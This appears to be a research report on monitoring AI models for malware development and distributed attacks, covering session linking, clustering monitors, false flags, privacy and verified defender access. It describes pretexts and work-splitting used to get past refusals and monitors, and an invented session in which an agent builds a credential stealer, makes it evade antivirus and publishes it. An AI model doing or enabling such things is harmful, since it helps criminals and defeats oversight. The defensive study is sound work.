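The benchmark's rules are hard to apply to malware development. In the following invented session, an agent writes and tests a credential stealer on the user's computer.

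| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Asks for a program that gathers data saved by web browsers |
| 2 | Agent | Announces a program that will collect passwords and send them to a server |
| 3 | Agent | Writes the first draft |
| 4 | Agent | Runs it on a test machine that holds only invented passwords |
| 5 | Tool | Reports a crash |
| 6 | Agent | Revises the program and runs it again |
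| 7 | Tool | Reports that the invented passwords reached the server |
| 8 | User | Complains that a security product flags the file |
| 9 | Agent | Agrees to change the file so that the product no longer flags it |
| 10 | Agent | Revises the file and scans it |
| 11 | Tool | Reports that the product still flags it |
| 12 | Agent | Revises and scans it again |
| 13 | Tool | Reports that the product no longer flags it |
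| 14 | User | Asks the agent to offer the file to the public as a game add-on |
| 15 | Agent | Announces that it will upload the file |
| 16 | Agent | Uploads it |

Under the benchmark's labelling rules, the window opens at message 15 and closes at message 16, after all the debugging is over. The rules count an action as harmful only if it causes damage, unauthorised access or an irreversible bad outcome. The first draft (message 3), the first test (4) and the first working version (7) are also plausible places for the window to open, but a draft that stays on the user's computer and a test with invented passwords don't meet that definition.

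If the user takes the finished file after message 13 and distributes it by hand, there may be no time to intervene. The rules include a category for harmful files that the agent never sends anywhere, but they also state that drafting alone harms nobody.

One could instead treat the creation of malware as the harmful goal. The agent then commits to the goal in message 2, and the window closes at the next tool call, which is the first draft in message 3. This is before the debugging begins, because the definition assumes that the first tool call after the commitment achieves the goal, and here the first draft doesn't work yet. The other choice of goal also misses the debugging, since its window opens only after the debugging has ended.

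For a provider that wants to stop malware before anyone can use it, a more useful window would run from message 9 to message 12. By message 9, the success test has revealed a likely purpose, and the agent has agreed to pursue it. After message 12, the user has a working file that the security product doesn't detect, and closing the account won't remove it. If the user had stated a criminal purpose in message 1, the window should start at the first draft. A flag in this window would still not prove misuse, because a penetration tester's session could contain the same messages from 8 to 13.

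In a human-relayed loop, the provider has even less information. Its last chance to intervene is the reply containing the final correction, but neither the provider nor the user knows yet that the correction will work. The provider therefore has to decide based on purpose and treat every correction as if it might be the last.

### How closely the tests resemble malware debugging

None of these studies tested a monitor on a record of someone debugging real malware. The Oxford transcripts are the most similar in form because they show an agent calling tools and reading the results. But no code ran, and an error appeared only if Gemma 4 happened to write one, so the transcripts are a poor source of realistic examples of repeated failures or converging revisions. The harmful sessions were also fairly short, averaging about 30 messages, or 42 with harmless requests mixed in.

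The tasks also differ in structure. Each request in a decomposition attack adds a new part of the plan, so the evidence accumulates. In a debugging loop, the user may reveal the purpose once and then send dozens of messages about the same error. A judge that reads everything can still find the revealing message if it remains in the transcript, but the later messages may add no evidence.

The benchmark comes closest to this when it mixes in harmless requests. Doing so reduced the share of harmful tasks that the prompted monitors caught by only one to five percentage points, which suggests that they can work despite some irrelevant material. But a long debugging session could contain far more of it. The benchmark's harmless requests were also unrelated to the harmful task, while the routine repairs in a malware session are part of it.

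Google's researchers imitated a different feature of coding sessions by placing a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. Prompts in the harmless version averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The selected probe's 3.03% miss rate is encouraging for cases where a single message reveals the user's malicious intent. When no single message does, its 26.25% miss rate on conversations that gradually become malicious is probably a better guide, although those conversations were synthetic and did not necessarily involve code.

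The harmless examples may matter even more. In the Oxford benchmark, the harmless split tasks were ordinary jobs with several steps. Google's harmless examples included security questions and conversations, which are harder to tell from attacks, but the paper does not describe a set of examples in which lawful programmers repeatedly repair exploits or correct false antivirus alarms. A monitor could therefore do well on both benchmarks by recognising that a session is about attacking computers, even if it could not tell who has permission.

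A more realistic test would pair sessions from banned malware developers with lawful sessions that have similar code, errors and numbers of revisions. It would score each monitor after every attempt and record how many versions the user obtained before the first flag. Only providers have enough data to run this test, and even they would have to link sessions across accounts for users like the ScopeCreep developer, who opened a new account for every change.

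## Linking work split across sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads one session at a time can only count the failures in that session. In the earlier example of a 200-line program, four versions failed before the fifth worked. If the user had reported each failure in a new session, each of the four sessions would have contained one failure and one correction. The longest failure streak would have been 1 instead of 4, and the monitor could not have detected that the revisions were converging, because each session would have contained only two versions.

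Splitting work across conversations can also obscure its purpose. If the user mentions in the first conversation that the program must stay hidden from the computer's owner, a judge that reads only the fourth will see what looks like an ordinary crash.

Splitting the work can also make models refuse less often. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) asked nine models for the components of two harmful products, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon. They requested these in one prompt, over several messages in one conversation, or in a separate session for each component. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half of what the product needed. The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the sessions were separate. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase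 in success. Neither product involved debugging, so the size of the effect may differ for malware.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its operators built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, checking whether stolen passwords worked and extracting data. Separate Claude agents carried out these tasks, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences.

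The framework kept track of the attack and combined the results from different sessions, so the operators had the whole history while each agent had only its own part. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a vulnerability, write an exploit and use it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

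Part of this work was an agent-run loop in which Claude wrote attack code, ran it and checked for a response from the target confirming that it had worked. Anthropic did not say how many of these runs failed. The group relied mainly on existing open-source tools and developed little malware of its own, so the case is better evidence about split work than about debugging.

It is not entirely clear how Anthropic recognised the campaign. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic joined evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic itself attributed the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack" and said that investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. It did not explain how they linked the sessions or how the group had spread its work over accounts.

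The volume of requests may have raised the first alarm. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could manage by hand. A provider can detect that rate without comparing the content of different sessions. But many lawful automated systems are just as busy, so investigators would still have had to link the tasks to discover that they formed an intrusion. Anthropic said afterwards that it was developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations.

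### What can link two sessions

A provider can look for several kinds of connection, and unrelated people can share all of them.

| Evidence | Example of a link | Unrelated people who may also match |
|---|---|---|
| **Account and network data** | The same payment card or internet address | Colleagues, students on one campus, customers of one reseller |
| **Repeated code** | The same unusual function in two programs | Users of the same public tool or template |
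| **Similar errors** | The same failure at the same point in a program | Anyone who meets a common fault in a popular library |
| **Similar meaning** | Two descriptions of one task in different words | Anyone who does the same kind of work |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an unusually detailed example of the first kind, although it concerns copying models rather than developing malware. Anthropic said that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and other details of their infrastructure. One company's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. A typical prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, was harmless in itself but became suspicious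 because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Code fragments are a promising way to link debugging sessions in particular, because a user who moves to a new account with a broken program usually has to paste it in again. Converging revisions are good evidence that two sessions concern the same program, though only weak evidence that the program is malicious. Even with disposable accounts, the ScopeCreep developer would have had to show the model some of the same code. No provider has published a measurement of how well code fragments link sessions.

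Exact matching fails when the wording or the code changes, and embeddings can help with that. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If every list is scaled to length 1, the similarity of two texts is their dot product:

similarity = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + … + e_d c_d

Here, e and c are the two lists, each containing d numbers. The result is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. "The secure connection fails" and "the server rejects our certificate" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be fairly close.

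### Keeping a record for each account

Linking sessions is easiest when they all belong to one account, but even then the provider has to decide what to keep from earlier sessions. A monitor can't reread a customer's whole history at every request, and if it keeps only the latest messages, it will eventually lose an early clue.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) proposed a monitor that keeps a user's most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent ones. It scores each prompt separately and stores up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones. When a new prompt arrives, a language model processes the stored prompts together and classifies the user as malicious or not.

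To test this, the researchers needed questions that a weak model couldn't answer and a well-protected model would refuse. They generated thousands of candidates and kept 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. They then split the questions into harmless-looking parts and mixed these with ordinary prompts. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, reading the stored prompts together raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller safety classifier, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge has to be capable enough to connect the parts.

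When one prompt in 400 was harmful and the monitor had to catch 90% of the attacks, precision rose from 0.4% when prompts were scored separately to 18.4% with the stored prompts. More than four in five flags were still wrong. The questions were also mostly about biology, and splitting questions up helped attackers less in cybersecurity.

Isak and Dressman's monitor stores what the user has obtained, whatever reason they gave for wanting it. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. The monitor then represents each session as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every component the model produced, and combines the rows with a logical OR:

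1010 OR 0110 = 1110

In this example, the first session produced components 1 and 3 and the second produced 2 and 3, so the account now has three of the four. The monitor flags an account once it has a set share of the components for any attack. Harmless sessions add nothing to the account's record, and components stay on it once the user has obtained them.

This design is suited to detecting an attacker who builds a program piece by piece, but it can't show debugging, because ten sessions spent repairing component 3 leave the same record as one. The monitor might still catch a malware developer by the components. A claim of defensive testing wouldn't change the record, whether it was false, like GTG-1002's, or true, so a penetration tester could collect the same components as a criminal.

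Both designs depend on the user keeping one account. Isak and Dressman leave linking related accounts to future work. Brown and colleagues (2025) argue that opening new accounts takes attackers money and effort and may look unusual.

### Clustering past conversations

Clio, the Anthropic tool that led to one of the malware developers described earlier, can group similar conversations without relying on account data. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*. A model first summarises an attribute of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Clio converts the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of group centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Another model then gives each group a title and description, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy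 that staff can explore.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Some of the misuse it found would not have been visible in any single conversation. In one large group, many accounts requested search-engine keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to obtain sexual role-play. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the format of several of these schemes varied enough that a search for matching text would have missed them.

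Clio works best on large patterns. Its designers warn that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and a malware author's dozen conversations might not form a visible group among millions. Clio also groups conversations by topic, so if those conversations were about failed web requests, they could end up among thousands of ordinary ones.

It is also an offline tool that staff run on past conversations. To stop the next reply, a provider would have to update the groups after every request. With 100,000 earlier transcripts, comparing every pair would take about 5 billion comparisons, and doubling the number of transcripts would quadruple that. K-means needs fewer comparisons, but it still has to go through the whole collection several times. Even comparing only the new request with every earlier transcript would take 100,000 comparisons per request.

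### Clustering requests as they arrive

The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues published in May 2026 avoids most of this work by comparing each request with the centres of existing clusters. If the 100,000 transcripts form 2,000 clusters, a new request needs 2,000 comparisons. The monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads the current session and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
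2. **Embed.** An embedding model converts the session into a list of numbers.
3. **Assign.** The monitor finds the most similar cluster centre. If the similarity is high enough, the session joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise, the session starts a new cluster.
4. **Accumulate.** The cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious sessions, without exact duplicates.
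5. **Escalate.** If the new session is suspicious enough, or the cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious sessions together and allows or refuses the request.

To trigger a review, the cluster's highest scores must add up to more than a threshold, and a minimum number of earlier sessions must have scored above a certain level. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review even if none of them would alone.

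In the following invented example, four accounts each ask for help with one problem in the same credential stealer. The ordinary monitor blocks requests that score at least 0.80. A session joins a cluster if the similarity is at least 0.75. The cluster goes to the judge when its three highest scores add up to more than 1.20 and at least three earlier sessions scored above 0.20.

| Account | Problem | Score | Similarity to nearest cluster | Sum of the three highest scores |
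|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A program can't read data saved by a browser | 0.40 | 0.52 (starts a new cluster) | 0.40 |
| B | The upload to a server breaks off | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| C | The program crashes when it starts in the background | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| D | A security product still flags the file | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.40 |

No single session comes close to 0.80, but the fourth triggers the judge's review of the whole cluster. The judge can then see that someone who needs to get past a security product may also be collecting browser data and sending it to a server.

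Only a small share of requests reached the judge, so the delay for about 99% of requests stayed close to that of the ordinary monitor. Brown and colleagues instructed the judge to treat repeated offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. This rule is sensible for finding distributed attacks, but it gives less weight to an ordinary debugging loop in a single conversation.

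### Results on simulated traffic

The researchers tested the monitor on attacks in which a supervising model divided a task among separate agents. The monitor saw only the agents' sessions, which the researchers mixed into 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
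|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The ranges cover several threshold settings. With a more sensitive setting at 100 times, the clustering monitor caught 85% of campaigns and interrupted 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to interrupt 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. Clustering also detected campaigns earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2 on one of the paper's measures.

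The ordinary monitor's 75% is surprisingly high, because it caught only about 20% of distributed attacks in an earlier experiment in the same paper. The researchers do not explain the difference. It may be partly because a campaign counts as caught after a single refusal, so each harmful request gives the monitor another chance to catch it.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the advantage of clustering persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly. The gap is 6 to 12 percentage points at 10 times and about 11 at 100 times, but the two tests have different false-positive rates, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. There is still good reason to expect narrowing, because with more harmless sessions, more of them will resemble a piece of the attack, end up in the same cluster, and draw the judge's attention away from the attack. On a large service, the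 ratio of harmless to attack sessions could be many thousands to one, and the study doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain.

Even if the advantage held, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean interrupting 14,700 of every million harmless conversations.

The harmless sessions were published records of coding agents and web tasks, and the attacks were exercises from hacking competitions. None of the traffic came from a real service. The researchers adopted a policy under which the monitor should refuse the exercises, but stressed that they didn't think providers should do so in practice. Because the exercises are difficult and have a definite solution, they are a reasonable substitute for real attacks when testing whether a monitor can reassemble a divided task. However, thousands of people solve them lawfully, so they are a poor test of whether it can recognise a criminal.

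Six testers with full access to the monitor spent two months trying to evade it. Their work led to improvements, but the researchers concluded that a determined attacker could still hide some evidence and partly complete a task.

That exercise also produced the result most relevant to debugging. The monitor was good at catching people who repeatedly tried to talk the model out of its safeguards, because they reused variants of the same prompt across sessions and accounts. As related material from other sessions accumulated, the monitor flagged more of their harmful requests. More material from a single conversation helped only at first. Someone debugging malware over several accounts also leaves a series of variants, so the same method might work, but nobody has published a test of it.

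### Unrelated people with similar sessions

The more popular a piece of code is, the more people will seem to be working on it together. When a public security tool stops working after an update, hundreds of its users may independently paste the same function and error message within a day. Their sessions will match on code, error and meaning, and many will also match on timing.

A course exercise is even harder to handle. Suppose 300 students must write an exploit for the same practice program. They start from the same template, make the same mistakes and work hardest on the evening before the deadline, many of them from the university's network. In the invented example above, three sessions that each score just over 0.40 are enough to send a cluster to the judge. If 2% of the students' sessions score that high, a class of 300 with one session each will produce about six, while a class of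 20 will usually produce none. The larger class gets reviewed only because of its size, not because its students are more dangerous.

The judge may still let them continue. Under its instructions in the study, it should not refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or a competition. But the instructions also describe the policy as deliberately cautious and able to block legitimate defensive work. If the judge gets it wrong, whichever student sends the next request is refused because of what other students wrote. That student can't correct the mistake by explaining their own work better, because the evidence comes from conversations they have never seen.

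A related problem arose during the two-month exercise, when ambiguous sessions stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused many false positives. The final version therefore removes duplicates and ranks the rest by how suspicious they are. Removing exact duplicates would help little with the students, because their programs would all be slightly different.

A provider can reduce wrongful links by checking how common a shared feature is. The likelihood ratio used earlier for misuse also works for pairs of sessions. In an invented example, 50% of session pairs from one campaign share a function. If 25% of pairs from unrelated students on the course also share it, the ratio is only 2. If just 0.01% of unrelated pairs share it, the ratio is 5,000. A provider should therefore discount code that it can find in public repositories or course materials. An odd function name that appears in three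 accounts and nowhere else is much stronger evidence.

Account data can also wrongly link unrelated users. Anthropic found one reseller that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed traffic from people copying models with requests from unrelated customers. Those customers may have bought access without knowing where it came from. If a malware author uses the same reseller, shared network and payment details will connect the author to all of those customers.

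Even a correct link doesn't prove wrongdoing, since the shared project may be an authorised penetration test. Anthropic says it takes no automated action based on Clio's groups alone. When a group looks suspicious, a small number of authorised employees read the conversations before deciding what to do. Brown and colleagues' judge decides within seconds and without a person. This is necessary to stop an attack in progress, but it leaves no time to ask whether a client had agreed to a penetration test.

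### The privacy cost

A cross-account monitor has to keep and compare what other people wrote to decide on one user's request. Brown and colleagues' design embeds every session and gives the judge extracts from several accounts at once. The great majority of those users will have done nothing wrong. Their source code can contain passwords, customer data or an unreleased product, and an error message may include the name of a person or company.

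Anthropic removes some of Clio's privacy protections when it uses Clio for safety investigations. In research on how people use Claude, the model leaves private details out of its summaries, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check because it needs to find individual accounts and act against them. It instead strictly limits who can see the results.

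Even the full set of protections may be weaker than it appears. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, with hardly any wrong answers. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

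In August 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The company reported that independent testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues do not think this rules out their attack, because the testers did not consider someone who can both add conversations to the data and read the published results. The attack is less of a danger for misuse detection, because outsiders never see the groups. An employee with access, or an intruder who obtained it, wouldn't need the attack, since safety results can already be traced to accounts.

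Some systems mathematically guarantee privacy, usually by limiting how much any one person's data can change the published result. This works for statistics about millions of users, but it conflicts with misuse investigations, which try to find the few people whose conversations are different.

In the simulated traffic at 100 times, comparing accounts raised recall from 55% to 65.8% without interrupting more harmless conversations. For attacks on hospitals or governments, catching one more campaign in every nine or ten could justify considerable intrusion, but that gain comes from a simulation, while the loss of privacy would affect every customer whose accounts were compared. Anthropic excludes certain accounts from Clio, including those of trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, so it can't link their sessions in this way.

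A provider could store fewer sessions by keeping only those that already look somewhat suspicious. In the example with four accounts, a minimum score of 0.30 would have kept account B's session out of the cluster's memory. Only two earlier sessions would then have been in memory when account D's request arrived, so the judge would have had to wait for a fifth session. That session might never have come if D's correction was the one that made the malware work.

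## Lawful security work, false alarms and the choice of response

A provider may link every session in a project and still find that the project is lawful. Security specialists write exploits, reverse-engineer malware and test whether antivirus products detect an attack, and their prompts can match an attacker's word for word. Requests that are equally useful for lawful security work and for attacks are called dual-use.

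Anthropic classifies vulnerability exploitation and the development of offensive security tools as "high risk dual use". It blocks this work by default but lets defenders apply for an exemption. Some other work stays blocked for everyone. In an email reproduced by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's Safeguards team said that even verified customers may not develop ransomware. An approved defender may therefore debug an exploit with Claude but not ransomware, even if the two debugging loops look similar.

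### Lawful work with the same loop

| Work | What the specialist keeps revising | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Penetration testing** | An attack on a client's systems | The attack works, or the client's defences stop every version |
| **Vulnerability research** | An exploit for a newly found flaw | The exploit works on a laboratory copy |
| **Malware analysis** | Tools for opening and decoding a malicious file | The analyst can see what the file does |
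| **Detection engineering** | A rule that recognises malware | The rule flags the malware and ignores harmless files |
| **Training exercises** | An exploit for a practice program | The exploit works |

Detection engineering should be the easiest kind of lawful security work to tell from an attack, because the engineer wants security products to catch the malicious file and a malware author wants them to miss it. A monitor that only registers malware and antivirus results in the same session would confuse the two. A developer whose post appears on Bubbles was using Codex to write a script that detects malware signatures when a banner said OpenAI had flagged the content for possible cybersecurity risk. The developer blamed classifiers that react to content without regard to intent. This explanation fits what happened, but it is a guess because OpenAI did not explain the flag.

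Malware analysts are harder to clear of suspicion because they handle real malicious code and servers at work. Penetration testers and vulnerability researchers are even harder to clear because they need the attack to succeed.

### Permission, target, purpose and identity

A penetration tester's permission usually appears in a transcript only as a claim. An extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025 illustrates why such a claim is weak evidence. The criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

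The criminal known as GTG-2002 kept standing instructions in a configuration file that Claude Code read as background to every interaction. The file set out attack methods and a scheme for ranking targets, but it also included the criminal's claim to be testing network security under official support contracts. A monitor that gave this claim any weight would have done so for every request.

GTG-2002's choice of targets didn't fit its claim to be doing penetration testing. A penetration tester works from a list of systems agreed with the client, while GTG-2002 scanned thousands of remote-access gateways and pursued those that looked vulnerable. Targets are therefore good evidence when a provider can see them. Providers often can't, because the user is working on a laboratory copy or leaves out the address.

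The debugging revealed much less about the purpose. Claude Code produced disguised versions of a tunnelling tool, which carries traffic covertly through a network, so that Windows' built-in antivirus would not recognise them. When the first attempts failed, it supplied other methods. A hired tester might do the same, stop at the same point and write a report for the client. GTG-2002's purpose became clear only when it had Claude Code write ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000, after the debugging had ended and the data had been stolen.

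A verified identity is harder to invent than a contract, but it only establishes who the customer is. Someone else may steal or borrow the account, and a real specialist may attack a system without permission. One of the undergraduates in the Changsha group, GTG-10007, was interviewing for a job in offensive security, so a professional background would not have ruled that group out. Most customers have verified only a payment method, so a missing credential provides almost no information about them.

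### The competition pretext

In the hardest published case, a user linked to China told Gemini that they were in a capture-the-flag contest, which made their questions look entirely normal. Real contestants also fail repeatedly, revise their exploits and paste errors, and the practice system may run the same software as a company's server.

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, some of the later prompts also mentioned a remark supposedly made by another team. The user relied on the pretext for phishing, exploitation and developing a web shell, a small program that gives an attacker control of a web server. Google also reported that this went on for several weeks.

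Several details together count against the story. The contest came up only after Gemini had declined to give a detailed answer about a compromised system. Most contests don't involve phishing real people, and they tend to last days, not weeks. But each detail has an innocent explanation. A real contestant would also mention the contest after a refusal, and some practice sites are open all year. A monitor that checked each prompt alone would have had none of this evidence, while a stateful monitor could at least have kept the refused request and detected the phishing.

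The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros used similar stories, posing as a student finishing a university project and as someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. These stories are even harder to check than a claim about a contest, which has organisers, dates and known servers.

Google disabled the assets of both groups and strengthened its classifiers and the model itself so that Gemini could refuse to help with such attacks in future. It said it was still analysing how to balance usefulness and security, but gave no figures for how many real contestants the stronger classifiers now block. It may be safer to give very little weight to a user's claim to be in a contest, and to rely on evidence the user can't simply assert, such as whether the target belongs to a known practice site.

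### How many flags are wrong

In the earlier example of a million sessions, 100 of them malicious, just under 1% of the monitor's flags were correct. If recall were 80% instead of 90%, with the same 1% false-positive rate, the monitor would flag 80 malicious sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, a precision of 0.8%.

Only one flag in 126 identifies a malicious customer. Reviewers would need 840 hours to read all 10,080 flags at five minutes each. If the provider instead banned every flagged customer, it would ban 125 innocent customers for each malicious one.

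A second monitor that examines only the flagged sessions seems to solve most of this problem. If it has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it keeps 72 of the 80 malicious sessions and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Precision rises to 72 ÷ 172, or 42%, and the reviewers need about 14 hours. However, the two monitors together miss 28 malicious sessions, compared with 20 for the first monitor alone.

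This calculation assumes that the monitors make independent errors, meaning that the second is no more likely to flag a harmless session if the first has flagged it. But many of the first monitor's false alarms will be lawful exploit work. The second monitor reads the same exploit, the same failures and the same unproven claim of permission, so it will often make the same mistake.

Suppose 2,000 of the 9,999 false flags come from lawful exploit work, and the second monitor flags half of those but still flags 1% of the other 7,999.

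| | False flags left | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 100 | 42% | 14 hours |
| **Shared errors on exploit work** | 1,080 | 6% | 96 hours |

Tests by Kramár and colleagues give some reason to expect shared errors. Both their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding prompts, but the results don't show whether they flagged the same questions.

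A second stage is therefore more useful if it uses new evidence. A reviewer who can check that an address belongs to a training platform, or that the customer is a registered testing firm, can correct a mistake that another model reading the same transcript would repeat.

### Choosing a response

With precision this low, the cost of a wrong flag should influence what the provider does next.

| Response | What a malicious user loses | What a lawful user loses |
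|---|---|---|
| **Refuse the request** | One answer | One answer |
| **Switch to a restricted model** | The best model's help | The best model's help |
| **Slow the replies** | Attempts per hour | Time |
| **Send to human review** | Nothing until the reviewer decides | Some privacy |
| **Ban the account** | The account, until they open another | The account, its history and perhaps money |
| **Build a tailored classifier** | The chance to repeat the same method | Access, if their work resembles the case |
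| **Share indicators** | Servers and files that others can now block | Little, unless an address is listed by mistake |

A refusal works better against a single harmful request than against a debugging loop, because the user can return with the next error. Switching models can affect the rest of the loop. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that if a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5 or one of the Fable models as cybersecurity-related, Claude Code reruns it on the older Opus 4.8, and the session stays on that model until the user changes it back.

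Switching to an older model is a mild penalty for a false alarm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* describes how Jarred Walton, a former member of its staff, was checking software he was developing when Claude Code blocked the work. He switched to Opus 4.8 and carried on. But an older model that can handle a lawful developer's routine repairs can probably handle many of a malware author's too, so switching mainly protects against tasks that only the newer model can do.

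OpenAI also uses safety controls that block, slow or reroute a request. Slowing seems particularly suited to agents, because doubling the time an agent needs for each attempt halves how many it can make overnight. Slowed users keep their access, and a reviewer has longer to read the session before the code works. OpenAI hasn't published how long the delays are or whether they deter anyone.

After the GTG-2002 case, Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners, and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. It also started work on a second detection method so that its standard enforcement process would catch similar behaviour. It did not describe what either tool checks for, and no error rates are available.

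A classifier built around one case, such as GTG-2002, can easily flag many lawful penetration testers as well as imitators. GTG-2002's sessions contained ransom notes and stolen financial records, but also a security-testing operating system and a claim to hold support contracts. Real testers use such systems and hold such contracts too. If the training data includes few lawful tests, the classifier may treat these shared details as signs of extortion.

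Sharing indicators helps companies that can't see the conversations. In the ScopeCreep case, OpenAI thought quick reporting and cooperation with the code host might have reduced the malware's impact. A ban alone would have left the fake game tool available to download.

### Banning early or watching longer

The best argument for banning an account early is that the user keeps any working code after the ban. OpenAI caught ScopeCreep in what looked like its early stages, but the malware was probably already in use.

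Monitoring an account for longer before closing it can reveal information that hurts the attacker more than losing the account would. TEMP.Zagros triggered Gemini's safety responses, but it also pasted in a script that helped Google disrupt its wider campaign. If Google had closed the accounts at the first refusal, it might never have received the script. Anthropic banned a North Korean group's accounts before they sent a prompt, so the group revealed nothing and carried on elsewhere.

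Leaving an account open to watch it can also harm more victims. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude could find and exploit a flaw within hours, so the attackers could have reached several more organisations through an account left open for a few days.

The stage of the work seems a reasonable guide to whether a provider should intervene immediately or observe first. If an agent is already inside a victim's network, the provider should stop it at once. If the code still fails on a test machine, observing for a day is less risky and may show whether the user is an attacker or a student. The provider can reduce the risk further by refusing the most dangerous requests or supplying only a weaker model while it watches. No provider has published a comparison of outcomes under the two approaches, so this advice rests on a handful of cases and on reasoning about them.

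Most flagged users are innocent, so a provider that keeps observing until it has another piece of evidence also bans fewer innocent users.

### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that block fewer requests from security specialists who verify their identity. OpenAI's is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access. Anthropic describes its programme in *Cyber Verification Program*. The table lists the conditions in late 2026.

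| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Levels** | Blue and Red | Defense, Red Team and Specialized |
| **Individuals** | Blue, with a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key | Defense, with a paid plan and government photo ID |
| **Organisations** | A separate application with details of the organisation and its work | Business verification and security controls, plus proof of testing work for the Red Team level |
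| **Remaining limits** | Some blocks and refusals | Some blocks and refusals |

OpenAI's identity check includes a government document and the "know your customer" checks used in banking, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a hardware key, which makes it harder for someone with a stolen password to use a defender's account.

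Anthropic's access levels follow the kinds of lawful security work fairly closely. Defense Access covers malware analysis, detection engineering and vulnerability validation. Exploit development and penetration testing need Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations and by default to no more than 75 users. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this promise about future tests isn't evidence that any particular session was authorised. Red Team Access initially covers only an organisation's own systems, so testing firms need a second approval for client work, which is most of what they do.

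Verification can give users access to a model that completes far more security requests. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan" chỉ vì* reports an internal OpenAI test of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for the Red level, completed 95% of them, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Part of the gap may come from special training rather than fewer refusals.

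Verifying customers also reduces false flags. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 lawful exploit sessions in the invented example belong to verified customers, and the provider handles them separately. With the second monitor, false flags then fall from 1,080 to 330, and precision rises from 6% to 18%.

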